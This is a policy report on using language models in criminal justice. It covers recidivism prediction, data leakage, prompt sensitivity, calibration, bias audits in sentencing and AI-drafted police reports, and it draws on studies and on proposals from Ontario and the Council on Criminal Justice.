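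Testing whether a stated reason affected a model's prediction requires changing the fact it mentions and running the case again. In an example that Mallari's team published, GPT-4o was given the case of a 21-year-old with no record who was charged with battery. It wrote that his being a Black male "may also be a factor to consider", then predicted that he would not reoffend. The explanation doesn't show whether race affected the prediction, or in which direction.

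A model can also explain its predictions accurately and still predict poorly. In the sentencing trial, GPT-4o-mini's one-sentence reasons stressed past arrests and convictions. They described its method fairly well, since its judgments correlated most strongly with those facts. But prior record did not predict reoffending among the defendants in that trial.

### What text adds

*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measures how much written text can improve predictions of recidivism. It covers 982 women and 1,649 men in low-security treatment facilities in a Midwestern US state. Residents wrote short messages praising or correcting one another as part of their therapy, and the facilities kept about 206,000 of them. Within three years of leaving, 22% of the women and 25% of the men had returned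 to prison.

The researchers used BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. Their simplest method had three steps:

1. BERT converted each message into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning in context.
2. The researchers averaged these numbers over all the messages a resident had sent or received, to get a profile of that person.
3. They fitted a regression to the profiles, the facts known before entry and the record of who returned to prison. The regression penalised large weights, so that it would ignore most of the 768 numbers.

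The AUC was barely above 0.5, little better than guessing, with only the facts known before entry. It rose to between 0.70 and 0.72 with the messages, about the same as COMPAS in Broward County.

That improvement was large in good part because the starting point was weak. Risk tools usually reach an AUC of about 0.65 from age and criminal record alone. In these facilities, everyone had a history of crime and substance use, and the facts on file did little to distinguish one resident from another. Text would probably add less where the record is already informative.

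BERT also learned from local outcomes, as an actuarial tool does. The study therefore shows that the messages contained useful information, but not that a general-purpose model could find it without training on past residents. The parole transcripts are better evidence on that question.

Text has another advantage over a score like TIGER, which leaves out everything a prisoner does after he arrives. Nath and colleagues point out that staff could update a text-based prediction throughout someone's stay and give more attention to those at higher risk. But they also found that residents influenced each other's language, so a person's score might depend partly on who else lived in the unit.

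### Coaching, dialect and the authors of the record

The residents were writing to one another, and the prisoners in the transcripts were speaking to a parole board. Neither group was trying to influence a language model. If prisoners learned that a model would score their words, lawyers would prepare them for it, and phrases that once distinguished people who stayed out of trouble would become common in hearings. A prisoner with good advice might improve his score by choosing his words, which wouldn't change the points a scale assigns for a prior conviction. Prisoners without lawyers would be at a disadvantage. The model would also be less accurate on new transcripts than it was on old ones.

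*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* describes simulated trials in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, in either African American English or standard American English. Language models decided whether to convict someone of an unspecified crime, and whether to sentence a murderer to life in prison or death. They gave the harsher answer more often when the statement was in African American English.

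The statements did not come from court cases, and the other evidence in a real file should reduce the effect of dialect. The models are also older than those now in use. But the experiment shows why removing race from a file gives less protection when the file contains speech. A hearing transcript might never mention a prisoner's race but still show his dialect in his answers.

Much of the text in a justice file comes from officials and depends on their choices. Parole board members choose what to ask, so if they question a prisoner for twenty minutes about an old robbery, the transcript will be mostly about that robbery. After seeing the same argument, one prison officer may write that a man "raised his voice" and another that he "became aggressive". An arrest report from Chicago may even contain an old risk score. A checklist limits this influence because every official records the same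 few facts. A model that reads free text is exposed to all of it, and the explanation it gives for a prediction may not mention any of these choices.

### The HCR-20 comparison

The HCR-20 is a checklist that mental health professionals use to assess the risk of violence. It covers 20 factors: ten about the person's history, five about their current mental state and five about their future circumstances. The professional makes the final judgment without using a formula.

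In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, Farber (2025) had three experienced criminologists and three language models assess ten invented cases. The models were the versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini available in September 2024. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' average rating was 3.4 and the experts' was 2.8. The models gave a 4 or 5 in 47% of their ratings, compared with 30% for the experts. The models also agreed with one another more than the experts did, scoring 0.79 against 0.56 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

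The models cited prior violence 7.3 times on average, compared with 4.3 times for the experts. In one case, an expert acknowledged a history of violence but noted "significant improvement in impulse control over the past 6 months". Claude's assessment of the same man was that his "recurring history of violence indicates a high risk". The experts more often recommended gradual return to the community, while the models more often recommended intensive treatment. A parole board using such a model could have a milder version of Louisiana's problem, in which a prisoner's past outweighs what he has done since.

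The comparison can't show whether the experts or the models were right, because the people assessed were invented and there are no outcomes to check. The experts may have been too optimistic. The comparison is also weak evidence about the HCR-20 itself, since the models did not receive the manual and worked from general instructions to act as a clinical criminologist. Some of the published figures are doubtful. For example, Farber reports that 15% of the experts' 30 ratings were at the lowest level, which would be 4.5 ratings.

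The models' agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it might seem. If all three give too much weight to violence from long ago, they will make the same mistake, so consulting another model may add little.

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's suicide-risk ratings with those of experts, a task related to predicting reoffending. The model agreed moderately well with the experts overall but did poorly on some of the most critical clinical items, which suggests that overall ratings can also hide errors on important details. The researchers concluded that such models were suitable only for initial screening.

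### When the test data are public

A language model may have memorized the outcomes of the people it is tested on, which a points scale can't do. ProPublica put the Broward County records online in 2016, including who was arrested again, and researchers have copied them into many other public files. A model trained on text from the internet may therefore have been trained on these records.

Memorisation probably had little effect on Mallari's results, because a model that had memorised the outcomes would have been right far more than 65% of the time. But if a newer model scored 85% on the same defendants, it would be hard to tell whether it predicted better or had memorised their outcomes.

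Researchers face this difficulty when they test late-2026 models in medicine. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested forecasts of whether large cancer trials would be completed. Claude Opus 5.5 had an AUC of 0.92 and GPT-5.5 had 0.87, compared with about 0.72 for a conventional tree-based model. Both language models' AUCs are much higher than any figure in the reviews of sentencing tools. However, every trial in the test had reached its main completion date before the end of Claude's training data, and all but one before the end of GPT-5.5's. Their training data could therefore have included the results, so the AUCs do not show how well the models would forecast a trial still under way.

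The cleanest solution is to test a model on events that happen after its training ends. But if a model's training data end in 2026 and researchers follow people for three years after release, the results will not be complete until at least 2029. A quicker option is to use confidential court or prison records that have never been online, with names removed so that the model can't connect a case to a news report of a later arrest. Corrections departments already hold such records.

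### Different wording, different answers

The point total on the Public Safety Assessment is the same however the request is phrased. *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) tested how much language models' predictions depend on the prompt. It used survey data on 1,412 young Americans, 28% of whom had been rearrested within three years, and three prompts. One asked for an immediate prediction, one asked the model to reason first, and one added 30 examples with their outcomes.

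GPT-4o-mini's predictions were right between 47% and 71% of the time, depending on the prompt. Each test used 150 cases, so a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The best result was no better than predicting that nobody would be rearrested, which would be right about 72% of the time. A conventional model was right 76% of the time.

Chun and colleagues also tried a simulated courtroom, in which models playing a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue over the prediction and a model playing a judge decides. The results were steadier across models, but each case took more than ten times as much text. GPT-4o-mini and the small models in these tests are weak by current standards, and newer ones may be less sensitive to phrasing. A validation study would still have to use the exact prompt a court intends to use.

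The prompt should state which decision officials want the prediction for. Any estimate of a defendant's "risk" rests on an assumption about whether he will be supervised, and Zhang and Coston found that even the models of September 2026 often wrote prediction code that did not account for such questions unless someone explained them.

Even the same prompt can produce different answers on different days. The cancer-trial researchers had collected an earlier set of forecasts through a different service, and compared it with their main set:

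| Model | AUC, main run | AUC, earlier run | Correlation between the two sets of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.921 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.868 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek | 0.767 | 0.749 | 0.67 |

The runs have nearly the same AUC, but they can score the same person differently. Suppose the scores followed a bell curve and a court labelled the upper half high risk. If the correlation between two runs were 0.96, about 9% of people would change category from one run to the next. At 0.89 it would be 15%, and at 0.67 it would be 27%. By this estimate, two runs of Claude would classify people differently about as often as two of the equally accurate scales in Catalonia did. Predictive multiplicity arose in Catalonia because researchers could have chosen another formula, but with Claude it would arise each time someone ran the model.

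Some of the variation may come from the different service and from a looser method of reading the answers. Operators can also reduce it. When Mallari's team set the models' randomness setting to zero, Llama gave identical answers on all three runs of their basic test. Averaging many runs would also help, but someone would have to fix the number of runs in advance so that an official couldn't keep asking until he got the answer he wanted.

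### Probabilities that match what happens

Calibration was the largest gap in the evidence on conventional tools, and the gap may be larger for language models because nobody has fitted them to a county's past outcomes. Research by Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, cited by Mallari and colleagues, found that language models' risk scores were not calibrated. In Chun's tests, the models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

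Medical researchers report similar difficulties. *Will Large Language Models Transform Clinical Prediction?* (Yildiz, Nenadic and colleagues, 2025) lists poor calibration among the obstacles to using language models for clinical prediction. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues found that the language models they tested predicted less well than conventional models trained on a hospital's own records.

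Training on local cases can solve the problem in some settings. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi trained GPT-4.1 on 41,332 written accounts of police stops that lawyers had coded as legal or illegal. The model identified illegal stops with over 90% accuracy, and its confidence was well calibrated. It was right 95% of the time on the 85% of cases where it was most confident. But the task was easier than predicting reoffending, because the lawyers had coded the stops from the same text that the model read, while a parole transcript can't show whether the prisoner will be arrested in two years' time.

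A court could also correct the probabilities without retraining the model. Suppose a model gave 200 past defendants a 60% chance of a new arrest, and 70 of them were arrested. The court can then report 35% whenever the model outputs 60%. This correction requires the same local outcome data as a conventional tool, so the court loses some of the convenience of a model that works without any. It also applies only to the model that produced the 200 estimates.

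### When the provider changes the model

The Public Safety Assessment gives the same points for the same facts until someone revises it, but a court that rents access to a language model doesn't control when the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how such changes affect a test for bias. The study asked models from five providers how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total.

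The first round, in September 2025, used four models. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service that the study used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but the advantage it gave founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The replacements for the other three had the same bias to different degrees, and in one case the bias now affected whether the model invested at all instead of how much it invested.

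Investment decisions differ greatly from parole decisions, but the results suggest which findings about a risk model would last. A general tendency, such as predicting too much reoffending, might well persist through an update that changes an exact figure, such as the 35% that a court had substituted for 60%. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice of a change, and that they gave less notice than promised in both cases that could be checked. Courts already struggle to validate conventional tools every few years. A three-year follow-up study of a rented model would probably describe a model that the provider no longer offers.

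Facchini recommends recording the exact model version with every answer and doing a new audit whenever the model changes. A prison service could avoid such changes by running an open model on its own computers, where no provider can alter or retire it. The service could then test one version for as long as it needed, but it would have to keep using that version while better ones appeared.

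## Language models that propose sentences and draft police reports

Courts and police can also use language models to recommend prison terms or write first drafts of police reports. Researchers can check a forecast against later arrests, but they have no record of what sentence an offender deserved. Other officials treat police reports as the facts of a case, so a mistake in one can reach a prosecutor, a judge and eventually a risk score.

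### Sentences close to the judges' average

Researchers at the University of Haifa gave two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers conclude that models with suitable prompts can sentence more accurately than judges.

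They accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argue that a model closer to the average is also closer to any plausible correct answer. This is only partly right. Suppose five judges give the same offender 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 7 years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 1.6 years. If the right sentence is 5 years, the judges are wrong by an average of 2.4 years, and a model that answered 7 would be wrong by 2. The error of an answer exactly at the average is never larger than the judges' average error, whatever the right sentence is, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

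But a model that answered 8 would be closer to the average than the typical judge is and still make a larger error, of 3 years. Most of these judges are too harsh, and the model would be harsher still. Comparing a model's answers with the average can't detect an error that most judges share.

The Haifa result therefore shows consistency, which is worth having but easy to achieve without good judgment. A court that gave every burglar three years would be perfectly consistent. The study used only two cases, so it can't show much about whether the models respond sensibly to differences between crimes.

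Another Haifa study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), used real cases and found a strong correlation between the models' sentences and those the courts had imposed. This is better evidence that models can tell serious cases from minor ones, but the benchmark is still what judges did. If the courts had given one ethnic group longer sentences for the same crimes, a model would need to do the same to match them perfectly.

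The parole pilot *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug and violent offences. Agreement is an even weaker standard here, because boards differ so much in how often they grant parole. A model that refused every applicant would have agreed with Louisiana's board in 74% of hearings during Governor Landry's first two years. The sample is also small. If each type of offence had 50 cases and a model agreed with the officials in 80% of them, the margin of error for each type would be about 11 percentage points.

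### Changing one detail of a case

A more direct test of fairness is to change one detail that should not matter and see whether the sentence changes. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, did this with 16 language models and 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They chose 65 details with 161 possible values between them, which produced 177,100 versions of the cases. The details included:

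| | The crime and the people involved | The court process |
|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics | Defendant's sex, ethnicity, age and education | Defence lawyer's sex, judge's age |
| Other details | Date, time and place of the crime | Level of court, length of trial, whether the court broadcast it online |

They left out cases where the law makes a detail relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

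Their first measure, inconsistency, is the share of cases in which changing a detail changes the model's answer. The second, bias, is whether the changes tend to go in one direction. Suppose researchers change the defendant from a man to a woman in 100 cases, and 30 sentences change by six months each, so the inconsistency is 30%. If 15 sentences get longer and 15 get shorter, there is no bias on average. If all 30 get longer, the model gives women an average of 1.8 months more than men for the same crimes. The third measure is whether the model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others.

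Hu and colleagues found all three problems across the models. Bias was strongest for personal characteristics, and slightly stronger for details of the court process than for details of the crime. An audit that varied only the defendant's race and sex would therefore miss part of it. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer. The study predates the best models of late 2026, but its results give no reason to assume that the problem disappears as models improve.

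Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased. One possible reason is that the Chinese courts' own sentences were biased, and models that matched them more closely reproduced more of that bias. The correlation can't confirm this, but if it is the reason, a court that chose a model by how closely it matched past sentences, the standard in the Haifa studies, could end up with one of the more biased models.

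### Language models in police files

Police forces have already used language models on live cases. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, list 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to the models within five years, including summarising intelligence, searching video, translating interviews and drafting witness statements. They identify 17 risks and consider whether each could cause a weak case to go ahead or a strong one to fail.

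Additions and omissions are among the most serious errors. During a pilot in Hertfordshire, a tool that drafted witness statements described a woman as having "average height and brown hair", although nobody in the interview had described her. If a witness signs a statement containing such an invention, a defence lawyer can use it to attack her credibility. Even if the invention is deleted, police should list the earlier draft among the material they disclose, and the defence could use it to suggest that she had changed her story.

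Omissions can be just as damaging. Many models have safeguards against offensive language, so a tool might remove a threat or insult whose exact words are needed to prove the offence. A summary can also leave out a relevant fact because of how an officer phrased the request. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which one participant warned that an error in a handover summary would persist because the next officer would start from it.

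The risk from an AI tool's omissions depends on what the officer would have done without it. A tool that searches weeks of street video for a person on a bicycle may miss some frames, but any it finds are a gain if nobody had time to watch the video. A summary of ten witness statements is riskier if the officer would otherwise have read all ten.

Calder and colleagues mostly reason from examples and do not measure how often these errors occur. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) provides some evidence from the Hertfordshire pilot. The first version of the tool used recordings of video calls with victims of domestic abuse to produce a statement in two or three minutes for the officer and the victim to check. The statements had few spelling mistakes but contained small errors, omissions, and words that witnesses would not normally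 use. The tool helped officers who struggled with writing, while experienced officers wrote better statements without it. A revised version was ready for its first trials by the time the evaluation appeared.

The national police AI programme has since told some forces to stop using AI to write court statements until they have completed proper assessments, according to VinciWorks' *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*.

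### Draft One and its evaluations

The best-known American product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells body cameras and Tasers. It uses technology from OpenAI to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a report for the officer to edit. Fortune (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant who used it to draft a report that would normally have taken him 30 to 45 minutes. Because Draft One works from audio, it leaves out whatever the officer saw or smelled unless someone mentioned it aloud. A rival, Code Four, also uses the video and has customers in about 165 agencies, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026).

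Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* notes that Axon advertises Draft One with a Colorado police department's testimonial that the tool cut report-writing time by 82%. Independent evaluations have not found similar savings. A randomized trial, *No Man's Hand* (2024), found that Draft One saved no time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped it after three months, and EFF, a digital rights group, reports that reviewing drafts had cut into the time officers saved. The Hertfordshire tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to figures quoted by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes AI-drafted reports.

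Users often think more highly of a tool than its measured effects warrant. In a survey after a randomized trial at one agency, 48% of officers who had used the AI tool said it saved them time, and supervisors thought that reports had improved (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025, *Writing at the speed of hype*). Dane County's commissioner was similarly confident in a risk score that had no detectable effect on outcomes.

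Adams, Barter and colleagues (2026), in *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*, asked 92 police supervisors to assess 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, without saying which. The supervisors did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Their ratings of overall quality did not differ reliably between the two groups.

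The accuracy result is only suggestive. The researchers estimated effects on six qualities, and even if Draft One affected none of them, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result (assuming the six were independent). All six estimates were worse for the AI-assisted reports, which supports the finding, though a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities at once. The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, not how many errors they contained.

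The supervisors would have approved about 22% of the reports as written, whether or not AI had helped draft them. They considered the AI-assisted reports less accurate but did not send back more of them.

### From a drafting error to a risk score

Plausible errors in AI-drafted police reports are more dangerous than absurd ones. In Heber City, Utah, a tool picked up a Disney film playing in the background, and its report had the officer turning into a frog, which was too absurd to do harm. Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025) describes a plausible error in King County, Washington. Prosecutors there told local police not to use AI for reports after seeing one that was otherwise excellent but mentioned an officer who had not been present.

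Suppose a woman pushes past an officer in a doorway, but an AI-drafted police report leaves out the word "past" and so describes an assault: "She pushed the officer." If nobody notices the error, prosecutors may charge her with assault. If police arrest her for something else while that charge is pending, it will add 3 points to her new-arrest total on the Public Safety Assessment. If she pleads guilty to a misdemeanor that the county classes as violent, the conviction will add 2 points to her new-arrest total and 2 to her violent-arrest total in any later case.

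The evidence for each step is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A tool puts an error in a draft | Documented in Utah, Washington and Hertfordshire |
| The error gets past the officer and supervisor | Partly documented: prosecutors saw the Washington report, and supervisors approved AI-assisted reports as often as others |
| The report affects a charge, bail decision or plea | Documented for police reports in general, inferred for AI drafting errors |
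| The charge or conviction adds points to a score | Documented in the assessment's published formula |
| A judge detains someone because of those points | Inferred |

On the third step, the law professor Andrew Ferguson told ABC 17 News that police reports can influence whether a prosecutor takes a case and whether a judge holds someone without bond. No widely reported case involves an AI drafting error that carried through to a risk score, but such an error would be hard to detect. The right to correct wrong answers, which Wisconsin's justices offered Eric Loomis as a protection, would not help the woman, because she does have the conviction and could find every answer on her assessment form correct.

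Officers usually write the report after making the arrest, so a drafting error can't have caused that arrest. A tool that counts only arrests is therefore less exposed to drafting errors than one that counts charges or convictions. A language model that reads the report itself is the most exposed, because an error can affect its prediction even if prosecutors drop the charge.

Language models can also influence risk scores more directly. The Hertfordshire tool used the same transcript to prepare a domestic abuse risk assessment, though an officer decided the final rating. Calder and colleagues warn that a model filling in such forms could change the emphasis according to the offender's race or sex. Overstating the risk could contribute to an unnecessary prison sentence, and understating it could leave a victim in danger.

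A slant could enter police reports the same way an error could. Stanley (2026) points out in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a company selling both police equipment and report-writing software has an interest in how reports describe its equipment. It could, for example, train the software to present a Taser favourably. Stanley describes only an incentive, and there is no widely reported evidence that any company has done this. Each report might look reasonable alone, so finding a slant would require comparing many reports with their recordings. Police also compile crime statistics from reports, so slanted wording could eventually affect forecasts of where crime will occur.

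### Written advice and numbers

Every safeguard so far depends on a person noticing errors in the model's text. Judges often disregard risk scores, and Dane County's commissioner agreed with the risk tool's recommendation only slightly more often when he could see it. A page of fluent reasons might persuade him more, and a model's reasons can sound convincing without explaining its prediction.

The best evidence on written reports comes from an experiment on memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details significantly impaired participants' memory and changed their view of the incident, especially if they identified strongly with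 the police.

This effect matters when an officer edits a draft and later testifies from memory. It could be weaker for the officer than for people who had only read a summary, because the officer was at the scene. In the experiment, asking readers to look actively for errors and showing them the body camera footage each largely worked as a safeguard. But watching footage takes time, which the software is supposed to save.

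Participants in the British workshop worried about polished writing for a similar reason. When they tried a tool that summarised police video, they strongly preferred bullet points with time stamps to a narrative. An officer can check a time-stamped point against the recording in seconds, while a narrative can include a motive or a sequence of events that the recording doesn't show. The workshop did not test, though, whether bullet points led officers to catch more mistakes.

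None of these studies gave officials the same advice both as a number and as a paragraph, so they can't show which has more influence. Neither the experiment nor the blind review tested judges or lawyers. Presentation may matter, since judges' decisions in Kentucky changed when the state added a recommendation to the risk level.

A suitable experiment would give judges the same case files, accompanied at random by no advice, a risk score, or a written assessment containing the same estimate. Some of the advice would be deliberately wrong. If judges followed wrong assessments more often than wrong scores, the difference would measure their extra deference to text. The experiment would also need correct advice, since a judge who ignored all advice would avoid the wrong advice too.

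### One model in many courts

Individual judges make different mistakes. One may be too harsh on drug offences and another too lenient, and an appeal court that sees both can notice the contrast. If every court used the same language model, and it tended to add a year to the sentence whenever a defendant spoke through an interpreter, the same error would appear across the country. Lawyers comparing sentences from different courts would see a consistent pattern and might mistake it for a settled rule.

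A second opinion would also be worth less. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about a case and is wrong 20% of the time. A court could ask an independent adviser who is equally accurate, or it could ask the same model again. In the table, the model repeats 90% of its mistakes the second time:

| | Independent adviser | Same model again |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 64% | 78% |
| Answers differ | 32% | 4% |
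| Both answers wrong | 4% | 18% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 94% | 81% |

The judge can raise her confidence from 80% to 94% if an independent adviser agrees, but she learns almost nothing if the same model gives the same answer again. A model from another company may not help much more, as the violence-checklist comparison suggested. The Haifa study of real sentences also found that different models gave consistent answers, which could mean that the answers are right or that the models learned the same mistakes from similar text.

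The same problem can affect evidence. Two officers' reports normally provide some check on each other. If one tool drafts both from recordings of the same conversation, a mistake by the tool may appear in both and look like confirmation. Calder and colleagues also warn that officers' statements could be so similar that a defence lawyer accuses the officers of collusion.

One advantage of a shared model is that an error found in one court can be corrected in all of them. But errors might become harder to find. The bail studies relied on differences between lenient and strict judges. If every judge followed the same model, those differences would shrink, leaving less evidence of whether the model was right.

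### The Ontario and Council on Criminal Justice proposals

The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), published in October, makes 29 recommendations for police, prosecutors and courts. The main proposal is a provincial law, since no Canadian government has yet regulated how police or criminal courts use AI. According to Jacqueline So's *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (2026), the law would start from a precautionary principle and set mandatory risk categories. The commission wants agencies to disclose their use of AI, assess its impact and keep auditing it. Its report also recommends a public register of AI systems, a dedicated supervisory body and special rules for AI evidence.

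The Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organization, offers voluntary guidance to agencies. Its task force published a framework for assessing AI tools in March 2026 and three case studies in September. The case studies apply the framework to hypothetical uses of AI in police reports, legal work by public defenders, and the classification of prisoners (Roberts, 2026, *Critical Case Studies*). They guide an agency step by step through questions about who will use a tool, for what purpose, on whom, with what data, and whether the agency has the capacity to oversee it, but they do not rate products.

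The council's approach fits the evidence that the same tool can be reasonable for one purpose and risky for another. For example, according to the Justice Department's COPS Office, one US police department uses Draft One only for minor incidents that don't lead to arrests, after prosecutors advised caution. That restriction makes a drafting error much less likely to contribute to a criminal record. Agencies can adopt this kind of guidance without waiting for a legislature, but they can also ignore it.

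Ontario's proposals do more for the defendant. The woman in the doorway could learn from a register that her police force uses AI to draft reports, but her lawyer needs the first draft, the recording, and time to compare them to find the missing word. The commission recommends more money for legal aid lawyers to respond to AI evidence, and a centre to train them. A requirement that police keep every draft would fit naturally in its proposed evidence rules. In Wyoming, where three police departments are testing such tools, no law specifically requires them to keep the original or disclose that they used AI, according to SmarterArticles. Keeping drafts can also add work, as it did in the Hertfordshire pilot for the staff who had to disclose each version.

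Both sets of proposals depend on good tests of human review. An agency can require an officer to check each draft, but supervisors in the blind study approved AI-assisted reports as often as others despite rating them less accurate. An impact assessment, or an answer to the council's question about oversight capacity, could be required to include a test in which the agency inserts known errors into drafts and counts how many the reviewers catch during a normal shift. If they caught 60 out of 100, the agency would know that review alone was not enough.

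Auditors could likewise test a sentencing model by changing one detail at a time, as Hu and colleagues did. The audits would have to continue after launch, as Ontario proposes, because providers change their models.

Shared errors are harder for any single agency to manage. A police chief or court administrator who works carefully through the council's questions may conclude that a model is safe enough locally, without knowing that forty neighbouring agencies have chosen the same one. Ontario's register and supervisory body could reveal this overlap if the register names the underlying model as well as the product. Otherwise, two report-writing tools with different names could look like independent choices even if both send their transcripts to the same model.
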